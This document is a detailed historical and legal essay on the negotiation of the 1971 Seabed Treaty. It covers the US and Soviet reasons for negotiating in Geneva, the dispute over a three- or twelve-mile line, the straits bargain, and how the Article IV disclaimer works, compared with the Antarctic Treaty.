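The Assembly adopted resolution 2467A on 21 December. The UN General Assembly voting record shows that the Soviet Union abstained, along with Byelorussia, the Ukraine, Hungary, Cuba, Cambodia and Equatorial Guinea. Poland, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania voted in favour, so the Soviet alliance was divided. The most obvious explanation for the Soviet abstention is the boundary, since the final wording did not give Mendelevich what he had asked for. Moscow may also have disliked the committee's mandate to develop legal principles. At Rio, Sisco had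 found the Soviet bloc "unexpectedly rigid" in refusing to endorse any.

Under UN General Assembly Resolution 2467A, the Seabed Committee kept the right to study how to reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes and to make recommendations on this to the Assembly, to which it reported every year. It had to take into account the disarmament studies and negotiations under way elsewhere. The resolution neither instructed it to draft a weapons treaty nor forbade it to discuss weapons. *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, a short history of the treaty, states that the military issues were referred to Geneva at about this time, but the resolution contains no such referral and does not name the Geneva committee. It left room for negotiations that the two co-chairmen had already arranged.

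### American reasons for preferring Geneva

The clearest American statement of motive is in an interagency options paper that Smith sent to Kissinger in early March 1969, as the new Nixon administration prepared for the Geneva session. The paper acknowledged that the United States had "worked in the UN to transfer arms control aspects of seabed questions" to Geneva, and it set out arguments for and against trying to negotiate a treaty there.

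One argument for an active American policy was that it would help keep the discussions "in the forum which best serves US interests". If Washington did nothing in Geneva, the debate would continue anyway, and the Seabed Committee might "seize control of the issue under conditions less favorable" to the United States. The paper added that this could jeopardise other American aims, such as agreement on legal principles for the seabed, but did not explain how. Presumably, other governments might have demanded complete demilitarisation in return for the principles on ownership and mining that Washington wanted.

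The paper gave other reasons for making a proposal in Geneva. Having moved the subject there, the United States would invite accusations of bad faith if it had nothing to offer. A seabed treaty would also give the Geneva committee something it could plausibly finish, which might reduce pressure for a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. The arguments against a proposal were that the delegation could discuss the "vital factors" without proposing a treaty, that a limited ban would not satisfy countries wanting complete demilitarisation, and that restrictions on the seabed might lead to demands for restrictions on the waters above.

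Smith favoured a proposal. On 12 March, in a second *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)* (1969), he told Kissinger that the seabed was the only item on the Geneva agenda that seemed negotiable. The National Security Council met the same day and let his agency show interest in an agreement, but did not decide whether to negotiate a specific treaty.

When the Geneva session opened on 18 March, the Soviet draft proposed to prohibit all military use of the seabed, which added urgency to the American discussion. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, written in April by two members of Kissinger's staff, reported that the Joint Chiefs still opposed a treaty while the State Department and Smith's agency supported one. But there seemed to be general agreement that the United States should present any draft as soon as it had consulted its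 allies. This would strengthen its position in Geneva and "keep the UN Seabeds Committee from taking over the issue". The American draft followed on 22 May and covered only weapons of mass destruction.

These papers are good evidence that officials were thinking about the forum, but they should be read with care. The March passage comes from a list of arguments for a proposal, and the agency that most wanted to make one had an interest in describing the alternative as dangerous. By then, the original decision to use Geneva was at least eight months old. In May 1968, Foster had mainly wanted to counter demands for complete demilitarisation, and Clifford had mainly wanted to avoid unwelcome legal precedents. The fear of losing control to the Seabed Committee may have become more important later, once that committee was permanent.

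The fear was probably exaggerated as well. Under the consensus rule, the United States could have blocked any text in the Seabed Committee. A vote in the General Assembly was a more realistic danger, though even a majority there could only have embarrassed the United States. After Rio, Sisco planned to persuade Assembly members to proceed "through consensus rather than numerical majorities", because he thought the alternative was an open split between advanced and developing countries.

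American diplomats gave a more neutral explanation in public. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969) includes a speech on 7 October by the American delegate, Leonard, who argued that a seabed weapons treaty could not resolve complex questions of the law of the sea. He warned that if negotiators tried to make it do so, they would risk getting bogged down in national jurisdiction and resource exploitation, and might never agree on weapons. This argument supports leaving certain subjects out of the treaty, but it would have applied equally in New York, so it does not by itself explain why the negotiations had to take place in Geneva.

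### Soviet reasons for preferring Geneva

The Soviet side of the decision is harder to reconstruct because the evidence consists mainly of speeches meant to persuade other governments, whereas American officials' internal disagreements are documented in some detail.

In those speeches, Soviet delegates presented the seabed mainly as a disarmament question. Mendelevich called the military aspect "the very heart" of the matter. Roshchin, speaking just before Leonard in October 1969, said that stopping an arms race was much harder than keeping one out of a new environment, and cited Antarctica and outer space as precedents. On this view, the committee that specialised in weapons was a natural place for the discussion.

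Mendelevich also had a more specific worry about New York, which was that the Seabed Committee would be studying the subject too and might work from a different boundary. This would create a "double standard", with one set of proposals in Geneva and a weaker one in New York. He said he would not have spoken at such length if the Geneva committee alone were going to examine the subject, because experts would discuss the Soviet proposals there. He wanted the Seabed Committee's mandate to match the Soviet position, but did not ask the Assembly to remove weapons from it.

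Other Soviet motives are plausible. As co-chairman, the Soviet Union had an effective veto in Geneva, and it could deal directly there with the United States, the only country whose seabed weapons were likely to threaten it. A ban on all military use would have prohibited American submarine-detection systems on the ocean floor. It would also have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union if Nitze was right, in May 1968, that the United States had better access to the sea and more to gain from putting weapons there. No Soviet delegate gave any of these reasons. The closest thing to evidence of private Soviet intentions is a second-hand account in Smith's paper that, by March 1969, Soviet representatives had indicated that seabed arms control could be the next subject of serious negotiations between the two countries in Geneva.

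## Could a weapons treaty use a twelve-mile line without settling territorial waters?

Neither superpower proposed to ban weapons right up to its own shore, so the negotiators in Geneva needed a line on the seabed where the ban would begin. But governments had been arguing about maritime boundaries since 1930, and they might later cite any distance in a weapons treaty as evidence of what the law allowed. Chile, Ecuador and Peru had already based their 200-mile claims on President Truman's 1945 proclamation, as Osgood reminded Kissinger in June 1969, even though Truman had claimed only the resources of the continental shelf.

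### Three ways to draw the line

The options paper that Smith sent to Kissinger in March 1969 compared three ways to set the treaty's boundary. A fixed distance from the coast would be the easiest to determine and would treat all countries alike. It would still leave the United States a large submerged area for research and, if necessary, for weapons. The Soviet Union might also like it, because inspectors would have no rights inside the coastal strip. But a territorial sea is also a fixed distance from the coast, and states disagreed about how wide it could be. A narrow strip would also put most of the American continental shelf off limits for weapons.

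The treaty could instead have used a line of constant depth, as the 1958 convention on the continental shelf did with its 200 metres. This would have helped separate the ban from disputes over the water above, and it could have left much more room for weapons off the American East Coast. However, the exempt strip would have varied greatly in width. The line could run inside a country's territorial sea where the bottom fell away steeply, and the ban would then infringe that country's sovereignty. On a broad, shallow shelf, like the one along much of the Soviet Arctic coast, the treaty might hardly restrict the coastal state. Negotiators also lacked accurate charts of the depths.

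The ban could instead have started wherever national jurisdiction ended, whether a state defined that limit by its territorial sea or its continental shelf. Agreement would have been easier because no government would have had to defend or give up a claim. But the treaty would have implicitly strengthened the Latin American claims that Washington refused to recognise. It might also have encouraged states to restrict what others did in the water above. And it would have exempted so much of the seabed that the drafters thought it unconvincing as arms control. Mendelevich had made much the same complaint in New York the previous November.

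Each of these lines was already part of another dispute. The drafters preferred a fixed distance, ideally one that matched a future agreement on the territorial sea. Failing that, they suggested "a zone of special jurisdiction specifically for arms control purposes". This left open how wide the zone should be and whether the United States could propose a width without harming its interests elsewhere.

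### The bargain over straits

The twelve-mile figure was sensitive because of separate American-Soviet talks on the law of the sea, which had produced three draft articles by the end of 1968. Article One limited the territorial sea to twelve miles. Article Two provided for free passage through international straits and flight over them. Article Three gave coastal states limited preferential rights to fish beyond twelve miles.

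Osgood explained how the articles depended on one another. Many states already claimed twelve miles and had little reason to sign a treaty that only confirmed their claim, so the fishing rights were offered to persuade them. In return, the naval powers would get Article Two. Without it, their warships would have only innocent passage through many straits, and some governments did not consider passage innocent if a ship carried nuclear weapons, ran on nuclear power or was bound for Israel. If countries also refused overland routes, American aircraft might need Spain's permission to reach the Mediterranean.

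The Defense Department's position followed from this bargain. In Smith's paper, the case against discussing the boundary was that the refusal to recognise more than three miles was "one of the few things which we have to concede". About forty countries already claimed twelve miles, and the United States had already accepted that distance for customs enforcement and exclusive fishing. Accepting it for weapons too would in practice have conceded the point the United States was trying to negotiate. Defense therefore wanted to postpone discussing a precise distance until the government had decided whether to call a conference on the territorial sea. If other delegations insisted, the Americans could discuss methods of drawing a line without mentioning a number of miles.

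Those who were willing to discuss the boundary answered that the American position was already known. Washington had given the draft articles to about twenty governments, which therefore knew that it would accept twelve miles on the right terms. It had also offered to go beyond three miles at the 1958 and 1960 conferences, and when those failed, it said the offer had been conditional and went back to three. Besides, the pressure for wider territorial seas came mainly from fishing, which a weapons treaty did not affect.

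The point about secrecy only partly answers the objection, because knowing what a government wants in return for a concession is different from getting the concession for nothing. The point about fishing is stronger. A rule about where a government could put nuclear mines did not help it keep foreign trawlers away from its coast, so a government that wanted to do that would still have had a reason to bargain over the territorial sea.

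### Three miles in the first American draft

In April the two sides argued about an actual treaty text. The Joint Chiefs opposed any treaty, but they set out the terms they would find least harmful if President Nixon decided to present one. Their paper is attached to a note to Laird from Ware (1969), a senior Pentagon official, *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*. They wanted a three-mile band. They argued that discussing twelve miles before settling the question of straits would give "implicit recognition" to a twelve-mile territorial sea without securing the right to sail and fly through the straits. They admitted that three miles would be extremely difficult to negotiate, but thought proposing it would test how much the Soviet Union wanted a treaty. Ware advised Laird that he would probably win support for three miles if he offered to reconsider once the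 territorial sea was settled.

This was issue linkage, which makes agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another. Defense would accept moving the weapons line to twelve miles only after the naval powers had obtained free passage through straits. An opening figure that was very hard to negotiate also suited officers who thought the whole treaty had "a potential for grave harm". But the worry about straits was more than a pretext, since Nitze had raised it before there was any American draft, and the Joint Chiefs were still pressing it in 1972, when the treaty was no longer in dispute.

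Smith's agency wanted twelve miles from the start, and the State Department did not think the figure would damage the other talks. Keeny and Halperin, on Kissinger's staff, did not consider this or the other disagreements about the text "of overriding importance", because the United States would almost certainly compromise later, whatever it proposed first.

The Pentagon's position prevailed at first. In its instructions to American diplomats, *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), the U.S. Department of State described a three-mile band that applied only for the purposes of the treaty. A further clause, suggested by the Antarctic Treaty, was meant to keep the treaty from legally affecting the width of the territorial sea or rights to seabed resources. The department also warned that the American position might change during the negotiations.

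The one advantage of a three-mile line for arms control was that it exempted less of the seabed. But the Soviet Union claimed twelve miles, so a three-mile line would have extended the ban and the accompanying right of observation nine miles into waters that Moscow regarded as its own. Britain, France, West Germany and Japan claimed only three miles but were willing to accept twelve for this treaty.

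In July, Laird complained to Kissinger about the overlap between the weapons treaty negotiations and the law of the sea talks. Osgood judged the conflict between them "more tactical than substantive". Both departments wanted a twelve-mile territorial sea with free passage through straits, but they disagreed about whether the United States could use a twelve-mile line in Geneva before securing that passage. Osgood took the Pentagon's concern seriously, writing that conceding twelve miles for arms control would undermine the American bargaining position on straits.

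Osgood had been more pessimistic in June about a dispute with Peru, which was seizing American tuna boats within its claimed 200 miles. The State Department hoped to negotiate a temporary fishing arrangement that left the legal question open. Osgood did not believe that a disclaimer would protect the American position, because negotiating with Peru over access to those waters would concede that they were not part of the high seas. The weapons treaty was different because its seabed line only marked where the parties' own obligation not to place weapons would begin. It did not require anyone to ask a coastal state's permission to sail, fish or fly inside the line.

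### The case for accepting twelve miles

On 19 August the Soviet Union gave the Americans a new draft that dropped its demand for complete demilitarisation and banned only weapons of mass destruction. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969), the Soviet co-chairman said that this concession depended on American acceptance of a twelve-mile zone. The Pentagon had wanted passage through straits in exchange for accepting twelve miles. In return for a twelve-mile line in the weapons treaty, Moscow was instead offering a ban that did not cover American submarine-detection equipment on the ocean floor.

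In *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, written for Rogers's planned discussion of the offer with Laird, Smith (1969) described three miles as apparently non-negotiable and twelve as the only likely basis for a consensus. Smith wanted a quick answer because the Geneva session should already have ended, and delegates were staying on in the hope of a joint draft. If the Americans delayed, Moscow might return to proposing complete demilitarisation, which had been good propaganda. Smith also feared that without some success, the "impatient and excluded majority" in the United Nations might challenge the committee, which the superpowers controlled.

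Smith replied to the Pentagon on straits that the zone had a special arms control purpose and that both governments' drafts contained sweeping disclaimers. He thought holding out for three miles was more likely to damage the law of the sea talks than help them, because it could strain co-operation with Moscow. Six days earlier, the Soviet Union had sent a note calling for joint work on a law of the sea convention, on terms Smith considered satisfactory.

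Smith enclosed a longer legal argument, probably Stevenson's undated paper to Rogers, *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State (Stevenson)*. Stevenson gave five reasons for accepting twelve miles, the first of which concerned America's allies. Other maritime countries with three-mile territorial seas did not object to twelve miles for arms control, so an American refusal would look unreasonable, or like "a subterfuge to scuttle an arms control agreement".

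The United States argued that customary international law did not sanction territorial seas wider than three miles as long as the states most concerned refused to accept them. It had made this argument while accepting twelve-mile zones for fishing and customs, and Stevenson thought it could accept one for weapons too, if it and the other maritime nations reaffirmed their position.

His third and fourth reasons were about bargaining. A three-mile line could not be negotiated, and countries that wanted a weapons treaty would probably not support the law of the sea articles if they concluded that Washington was making their support a condition of the treaty. Linking the two might therefore lose the votes it was supposed to win. An open quarrel with the Soviet Union in Geneva could also endanger the joint campaign for the three articles. That campaign was public by then, and Stevenson said about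 thirty governments had received the American drafts. Each superpower needed the other's help to persuade them, so each had a reason not to let a few miles of seabed become a major dispute.

Stevenson's last reason was that the United States wanted to keep five ocean matters apart: seabed boundaries and rules for the deep seabed, seabed arms control, the law of the sea articles, the dispute with Chile, Ecuador and Peru, and procedures for scientific research. "Their combination in one big conference would dissipate our bargaining strengths," he wrote. He thought Washington could keep them separate more easily if it made steady progress in each forum.

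Stevenson did not explain in that paper how combining the subjects would weaken the United States, but he came close in December. In a second *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State (Stevenson)*, he warned that a broader agenda would at best raise the "Price" that other countries demanded of the maritime powers for a relatively narrow territorial sea. In a conference on three articles, the United States could offer twelve miles and some fishing rights in return for free passage. If the agenda also included seabed minerals and military uses, other governments could hold out for concessions on those as well. Stevenson was writing because the Assembly was moving towards a conference with this broader agenda.

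Stevenson's last reason appeals only to U.S. interest and doesn't claim that separation would be fairer or would serve anyone else. It also exposed a weakness in the Pentagon's approach. If Defense had held up the weapons treaty until it was satisfied on straits, it would have linked two of the subjects that Washington wanted to keep apart, and other governments could then have made their own links.

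### Agreement on the line

The United States accepted twelve miles in a new draft that it sent to its NATO allies on 11 September. According to the State Department telegram, the wording was designed not to prejudice American aims in the law of the sea talks. Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, had cleared the telegram in draft, so the Pentagon had at least accepted its being sent. It is less clear whether the legal argument had persuaded anyone there. The Soviet offer to drop complete demilitarisation may have mattered more.

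Agreement on twelve miles left two problems. If the ban started at twelve miles and a country claimed a territorial sea of only three, another power might place weapons in the nine miles between, where the coastal state had no sovereignty. The Americans proposed an extra paragraph to deal with this. They also worried about where the twelve miles would start. The Soviet Union treated large bodies of water along its coast as internal, and the Joint Chiefs had mentioned the Sea of Okhotsk as an example. Measuring from the outer edge of these waters would have exempted everything inside them, so the September draft measured from the low-water line everywhere.

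The joint draft of 7 October returned to the 1958 rules for measuring the twelve miles, together with general international law. It also took the twelve-mile figure itself from the 1958 rules, by starting the ban beyond the maximum contiguous zone, the customs belt outside the territorial sea. This solved the problem neatly because the United States had already accepted that zone's twelve-mile limit without accepting a twelve-mile territorial sea.

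Each co-chairman could describe the line in a way that suited his own government. At the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, Roshchin pointed out that, with a few exceptions, coastal states' territorial waters lay within twelve miles. Leonard spoke of the contiguous zone and said that the treaty had to be based squarely on existing international law. The final treaty kept the twelve-mile distance but gave the belt its own name, the sea-bed zone.

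### Was the Pentagon right to worry?

The Pentagon feared that other governments would treat the weapons treaty as American recognition of a twelve-mile territorial sea, leaving the United States with less to offer for free passage. By December 1969, in the first soundings after the joint draft, an American team had consulted France and eight African governments about the three law of the sea articles. Stevenson reported wide support for a twelve-mile territorial sea but only some support for free passage through straits, the imbalance the Pentagon had feared. But he connected the hesitation over straits with the Middle East and did not mention the weapons treaty. Many of the governments also complained that the conditions for preferential fishing rights were too strict.

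American policy on territorial waters did not change after the Seabed Treaty opened for signature. In July 1971 the United States formally proposed to the Seabed Committee that passage through straits be free, and it still offered to recognise a twelve-mile limit only in return. The following year the Joint Chiefs argued that, if this bargain failed, the country could fall back on the three-mile limit, which they still regarded as existing international law. They would hardly have argued this if they thought the weapons treaty had conceded that limit.

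Clift and Levine, two members of Kissinger's staff, did not share this confidence. In a 1972 paper, *Memorandum From Denis Clift and Melvin Levine*, they called the fallback "shaky, both legally and politically" because more and more countries claimed territorial seas wider than three miles. They also described objections to free passage, from Spain among others, over safe navigation and pollution. They did not list the Seabed Treaty as a cause of the wider claims or the objections.

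Co-operation with Moscow on straits also survived. At the *12th meeting* (1974) of the United Nations conference committee dealing with straits, the Soviet delegate, Kolosovsky, defended equal freedom of navigation for all ships passing through straits between two parts of the high seas. The 1982 Convention combined a maximum territorial sea of twelve miles with a right of transit through straits for ships and aircraft. This was essentially the exchange the Pentagon had wanted to protect, although the United States did not sign the Convention.

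The treaty might still have made some governments a little more comfortable with a twelve-mile limit, and no document could rule that out. But the American bargaining position was weakening anyway. The number of countries claiming twelve miles rose from about forty in early 1969 to 66 in 1973, and Osgood had noted that the United States never physically contested such claims and only filed written protests. Insisting on three miles in Geneva would not have reversed that trend and would probably have lost the United States the Soviet offer of August 1969.

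## How does the treaty's disclaimer clause work?

Article IV of the Seabed Treaty is a disclaimer clause, under which nothing in the treaty supports or prejudices a party's position in the dispute over maritime claims. The protection it gives depends partly on Article I, which contains the ban, and Article II, which sets the line where the ban begins.

### The ban and the coastal belt

Under Article I of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* (Irish Treaty Series, 1972), the parties agree not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed beyond the outer limit of the sea-bed zone. The ban also covers structures, launching installations and other facilities "specifically designed" for storing, testing or using such weapons.

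According to the record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, Leonard explained in 1969 that the ban included nuclear mines anchored to the seabed and launchers designed for nuclear weapons, even if the launchers could also fire conventional ones. Research stations and commercial equipment were outside the ban unless designed specifically for weapons of mass destruction. A submarine counted as an ordinary ship, even while it rested on the seabed. Leonard applied this rule to vehicles that could navigate in the water above, so it did not cover the machine General Wheeler had mentioned in 1968 if that machine could only crawl along the bottom. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State to the Mission* (1969) let American diplomats confirm, if asked, that such crawlers did not count as submersibles.

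The ban still applies inside the sea-bed zone, with two exceptions. It does not bind the coastal state, which may therefore place weapons anywhere within twelve miles of its shore, even if its territorial sea is narrower. The ban also does not apply to the seabed beneath the coastal state's territorial waters, an exception that matters mainly to other countries. The treaty does not stop them from placing weapons there, but they would need the coastal state's permission because it has sovereignty over those waters.

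The exception for territorial waters was useful to alliances. In May 1969 the U.S. Department of State told its diplomats that the first American draft left NATO free to deploy weapons in members' territorial waters with the coastal state's consent, but instructed them to confirm this only if another government asked. In October Italy's delegate asked that the text state clearly that a coastal state could agree to such installations.

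Neither exception authorises states to place weapons. In New York some delegates asked for wording that would not imply that coastal states were expected to put weapons in the exempt belt, and the final text provides only that the undertakings "shall not apply" there. Other agreements may still prohibit activities that the Seabed Treaty does not cover. Article IX preserves obligations under treaties that create nuclear-free zones, so a Latin American country that had joined the region's zone could not use the Seabed Treaty to justify bringing nuclear weapons into its waters.

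"For the purpose of this Treaty", Article II sets the outer limit of the sea-bed zone at the twelve-mile outer limit of the contiguous zone in the 1958 Convention on the Territorial Sea and the Contiguous Zone. The parties measure it by the convention's rules on baselines and in accordance with international law. They took the distance and the method of measurement from the convention, but not the customs and immigration powers that a coastal state has in a contiguous zone. A government that had never joined the 1958 convention would have to use its measuring rules only for this purpose.

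### The parts of Article IV

Article IV begins with the words "Nothing in this Treaty", so it applies to the ban, the boundary, the verification rules and the preamble. It prevents anyone from interpreting them as "supporting or prejudicing" a party's position. Both verbs were necessary because the United States did not want the treaty to support other countries' twelve-mile claims, and countries with wider claims did not want it to prejudice theirs.

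The clause protects a party's position on three matters.

Under the clause's wording on "existing international conventions," signing the Seabed Treaty does not change a party's position on the 1958 convention, even though Article II uses that convention. A government that rejected the convention does not accept it by signing the treaty, and a government that had joined it does not weaken its commitment. The word "existing" excludes later agreements such as the 1982 Convention, but the next part of the clause would still cover a party's claims under them.

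The clause refers to rights or claims that a party "may assert", which is broad enough to include claims that a government has not yet made. A country with a three-mile territorial sea in 1971 could sign the treaty and extend its claim to twelve miles, or to 200, the following year. Other governments could object, but they could not base the objection on the Seabed Treaty.

The clause leaves each party free to recognise or not recognise claims by "any other State", which covers governments that stayed outside the treaty as well as parties to it. The United States could therefore sign a treaty with a twelve-mile line and continue to recognise only three miles of territorial sea.

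The clause covers claims about waters off a country's coasts and about the seabed and ocean floor. It lists territorial seas and contiguous zones as examples of the waters, and continental shelves as an example of the seabed. The list of waters is open-ended, so it would also include an exclusive fishing zone or a bay that a country regarded as historically its own.

The clause covers the common heritage of mankind less well. A government that believed nobody could own the deep seabed could cite the non-recognition wording to keep rejecting national claims there. But the clause does not expressly reserve the common heritage itself or the position of a future international agency. The preamble recognises only the "common interest of mankind" in the progress of exploration and peaceful use, which does not imply common ownership or a share of the revenue. In November 1969 members of the Seabed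 Committee had put on record that the treaty could not prejudge the future rules for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, but the final text does not say this.

### A worked example

Suppose three coastal states claim territorial seas of 3, 12 and 200 miles respectively. All are parties to the Seabed Treaty, nobody disputes their baselines, and no other agreement limits where they may put nuclear weapons. The table applies Article I to three points off each coast.

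| Territorial sea claimed | 2 miles offshore | 8 miles offshore | 100 miles offshore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | Coastal state may place a weapon; another party may do so with its consent | Coastal state may; another party may not, even with consent | Neither may |
| 12 miles | Coastal state may; another party may with consent | Coastal state may; another party may with consent | Neither may |
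| 200 miles | Coastal state may; another party may with consent | Coastal state may; another party may with consent | Neither may, although the coastal state considers the spot its own territorial sea |

"May" here means only that the Seabed Treaty does not prohibit the weapon. The consent requirement comes from the coastal state's sovereignty over its territorial sea, not from the treaty.

The answers are the same for every state in the example at 2 miles, where all of them have territorial waters, and at 100 miles, because both exceptions stop at the edge of the sea-bed zone. The state that claims 200 miles of territorial waters therefore cannot use the exception for such waters to place a weapon at 100 miles.

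The width of the claim matters only at 8 miles. Off the three-mile state, this point lies outside territorial waters but inside the sea-bed zone, so only the coastal state may put weapons there. This closes the gap that worried countries with narrow territorial seas. It also prevents the three-mile state from inviting an ally to put a weapon there, although the twelve-mile state could.

The treaty does not define territorial waters, so parties could disagree about how to apply the exception off the other two coasts. The United States recognized only a three-mile territorial sea, so it considered the seabed 8 miles off the twelve-mile state to be under the high seas, where the exception did not apply and the treaty prohibited American weapons. The coastal state considered the same seabed part of its territorial waters, where the exception applied but the Americans needed its permission. If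 it refused, American weapons were barred on either view. If it agreed, the United States would be breaking the treaty by its own reasoning but not by the coastal state's. In most cases the parties could therefore apply the ban without first deciding who was right about the territorial sea.

No answer in the table implies that a claim is valid or invalid. The three-mile state may place a weapon at 8 miles, but this does not give it a twelve-mile territorial sea or suggest that it has claimed one. Another party that keeps its weapons away from that point is complying with the treaty without recognising anyone's sovereignty.

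A state that claims 200 miles of sea is the hardest case, because it gives up a military use of waters that it regards as its own. It might fear that accepting the ban 100 miles from shore would mean admitting that those waters are high seas. Article IV prevents other parties from drawing that conclusion. This is not unusual, since a government can promise to keep nuclear weapons off its own land without giving up the land. But Article IV protects only the claim, not the freedom to act on it in every way, so the state could not cite the disclaimer as a reason to ignore the ban.

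### How the wording changed

The American draft of May 1969 put the disclaimer in the third paragraph of Article II, which also set the three-mile line. The American delegate, Fisher, introduced it in a speech recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969). He said that nearly all members who had spoken on the subject wanted the ban to cover as much of the seabed as practicable. They also wanted to separate its boundary from disputes over territorial seas and national jurisdiction, and he said the disclaimer gave this separation "express recognition".

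Fisher argued that, with the separation established, a three-mile line was the best choice. It would cover roughly two million square miles more than a twelve-mile line, and it would leave no gap beyond narrow territorial seas because, he believed, no country claimed less than three miles. But a disclaimer that could detach a three-mile line from the dispute over territorial waters could presumably do the same for a twelve-mile line, as Smith argued that September. By then the Soviet draft also had a disclaimer, so both governments had accepted the principle before they agreed on the distance.

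The joint draft of 7 October moved the disclaimer to the second paragraph of Article II. The disclaimer already protected the claims a party might assert and its recognition or non-recognition of other countries' claims. It referred to waters off a country's coasts and to the seabed and ocean floor, but did not mention existing conventions or any particular zone.

The co-chairmen revised the draft on 30 October, and the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1969) sent it to the General Assembly with its annual report. They kept the disclaimer in the same form but added the American paragraph closing the gap beyond narrow territorial seas. The first joint draft had left that paragraph out, and the Dutch and Polish delegates had both pointed out the problem. The Netherlands had a direct interest because it claimed a territorial sea of less than twelve miles.

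The disclaimer met more resistance in New York. The United Nations' *Addendum to the Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (1970) describes five meetings that the Seabed Committee held in November 1969, mainly to discuss the draft treaty. The American and Soviet delegates both said the disclaimer was expressly designed to avoid prejudging questions such as the extent of territorial waters and the definition of the continental shelf. Some delegations called it insufficient and considered its reference to the 1958 convention unnecessary, since most countries had not joined that convention. There was also a demand that the treaty in no way prejudice states' positions on the continental shelf and the territorial sea.

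The objection about the convention had some merit. The October text protected a party's claims to waters and seabed, but it did not mention the party's position on the convention whose rules the party would be using. A government that had stayed out of the convention might reasonably worry that others would treat signing the weapons treaty as a general acceptance of those rules.

On 13 April 1970 Roshchin gave Leonard a revised text that dealt with these complaints. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* reproduces the text, in which the disclaimer is a separate Article IV that differs from the final version only in punctuation. The next day the department's *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State to the Mission* (1970) informed NATO governments that the Soviet Union had accepted almost all the changes the United States had proposed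 since the autumn. The new text incorporated, with few changes, amendments from Argentina, Canada and Mexico, which were meant to satisfy countries that had found the October draft inadequate.

The State Department did not match each amendment to particular words in the treaty, but the debate in New York suggests why most of the changes to the disclaimer were made. The phrase about existing conventions was a response to the complaint about the 1958 convention. The mention of territorial seas, contiguous zones and continental shelves addressed the demand for explicit protection. Since "waters" and "the seabed" already included these zones, naming them served more to reassure than to extend the clause.

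Moving the disclaimer into its own article probably had no legal effect, because the earlier versions had also applied to the whole treaty. But the move made it harder to argue that the disclaimer concerned only the measurement of the twelve-mile line, which was the subject of the article that had contained it.

The revised text made a related change to the ban. The October draft had applied the ban beyond the "maximum contiguous zone", an awkward term for a country whose territorial sea already reached twelve miles or more. The new draft replaced this term with "sea-bed zone", which probably also explains why the exception for territorial waters first appeared in April 1970. A rule for the contiguous zone did not obviously apply to the territorial sea inside it, but the sea-bed zone includes the seabed beneath the territorial sea. Without the exception, the ban would have prevented allies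 from placing weapons there with the coastal state's consent.

### The Antarctic precedent

The American drafters took the idea for the disclaimer from the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Exploitation of Antarctic Resources* (1978) reprints. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own. The Antarctic negotiators had to find rules that all these governments could accept without settling who owned the continent.

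Article IV of the Seabed Treaty closely resembles the first of the two paragraphs in Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty. That paragraph bars anyone from interpreting the Antarctic Treaty as renouncing an existing claim, weakening the basis for a claim, or prejudicing a party's position on recognising other countries' claims. The Seabed Treaty's version covers many kinds of maritime rights, not only sovereignty over territory.

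The Seabed Treaty has no counterpart to the second paragraph of the Antarctic article. While the Antarctic Treaty is in force, that paragraph prevents anything done in Antarctica from serving as a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim to sovereignty, and it bars new claims and the enlargement of existing ones. A country can therefore run a research station for fifty years without strengthening its claim to the land beneath it, and its rivals have less reason to build stations in response.

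The Antarctic Treaty therefore freezes the dispute over territory, while the Seabed Treaty only avoids taking a side in the dispute over the sea. Article IV of the Seabed Treaty would not stop a party from extending its territorial sea, enforcing the new limit against foreign ships and later citing that enforcement as evidence of its rights.

A similar freeze would have been very difficult to negotiate for the oceans. Many coastal states were still extending their claims and would hardly have agreed to stop in exchange for a ban on weapons that most of them did not have. The superpowers also wanted to avoid a freeze because it would have interfered with their bargain over straits. A ban on new claims would also have been a decision about the law of the sea, and the disclaimer was meant to keep such decisions out of the treaty.

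### Where the protection ends

Article IV governs how people may interpret the treaty and has no effect on what governments do outside it. Much of the law of the sea is customary, meaning that it develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law permits or requires it. A court deciding how wide a territorial sea could be would have no basis for treating a signature on the Seabed Treaty as acceptance of twelve miles. It could still consider the laws that the same governments passed, the foreign ships they stopped, and the claims they protested or left unchallenged. If enough of this practice supported a twelve-mile limit, that limit could become customary law consistently with Article IV.

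The disclaimer also leaves unresolved some disputes about where the ban applies, including the one over Soviet internal waters. If the Soviet claim to the White Sea was valid, the ban did not apply there; otherwise, it applied beyond twelve miles from the shore. Article IV prevents either side from citing the treaty as proof that it was right, but they could still disagree about whether a weapon in the White Sea violated the treaty. Japan's delegate expected governments to decide such questions case by case under international law.

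Checking for violations could produce a similar conflict. Suppose a party sends a ship to observe an installation 100 miles off the coast of the state that claims a 200-mile territorial sea. The ship's government would say the ship is on the high seas, and the coastal state would say it is in territorial waters. Article IV preserves both positions, so it could not settle whether the ship had a right to be there.

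## Why did some coastal states still object?

Article III of the Seabed Treaty lets each party check what other parties are doing on the seabed beyond the twelve-mile zone. Much of this area is some country's continental shelf. The disclaimer in Article IV protected maritime claims, but it did not settle what foreign inspectors could do on a country's shelf or whether they had to ask first.

### Inspectors on the continental shelf

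The Soviet draft of March 1969 would have opened all seabed installations to inspection by any party that offered the same access in return. According to FAS, the Soviet Union took this rule from the Outer Space Treaty. The Americans objected that nobody claimed jurisdiction on the moon, whereas many countries claimed parts of the seabed and were already working there. They also thought a ban on weapons of mass destruction did not need full inspection, because other countries would notice a violation. They reasoned that launchers would be large and difficult to install secretly, and that no government would break the treaty for only one or two weapons.

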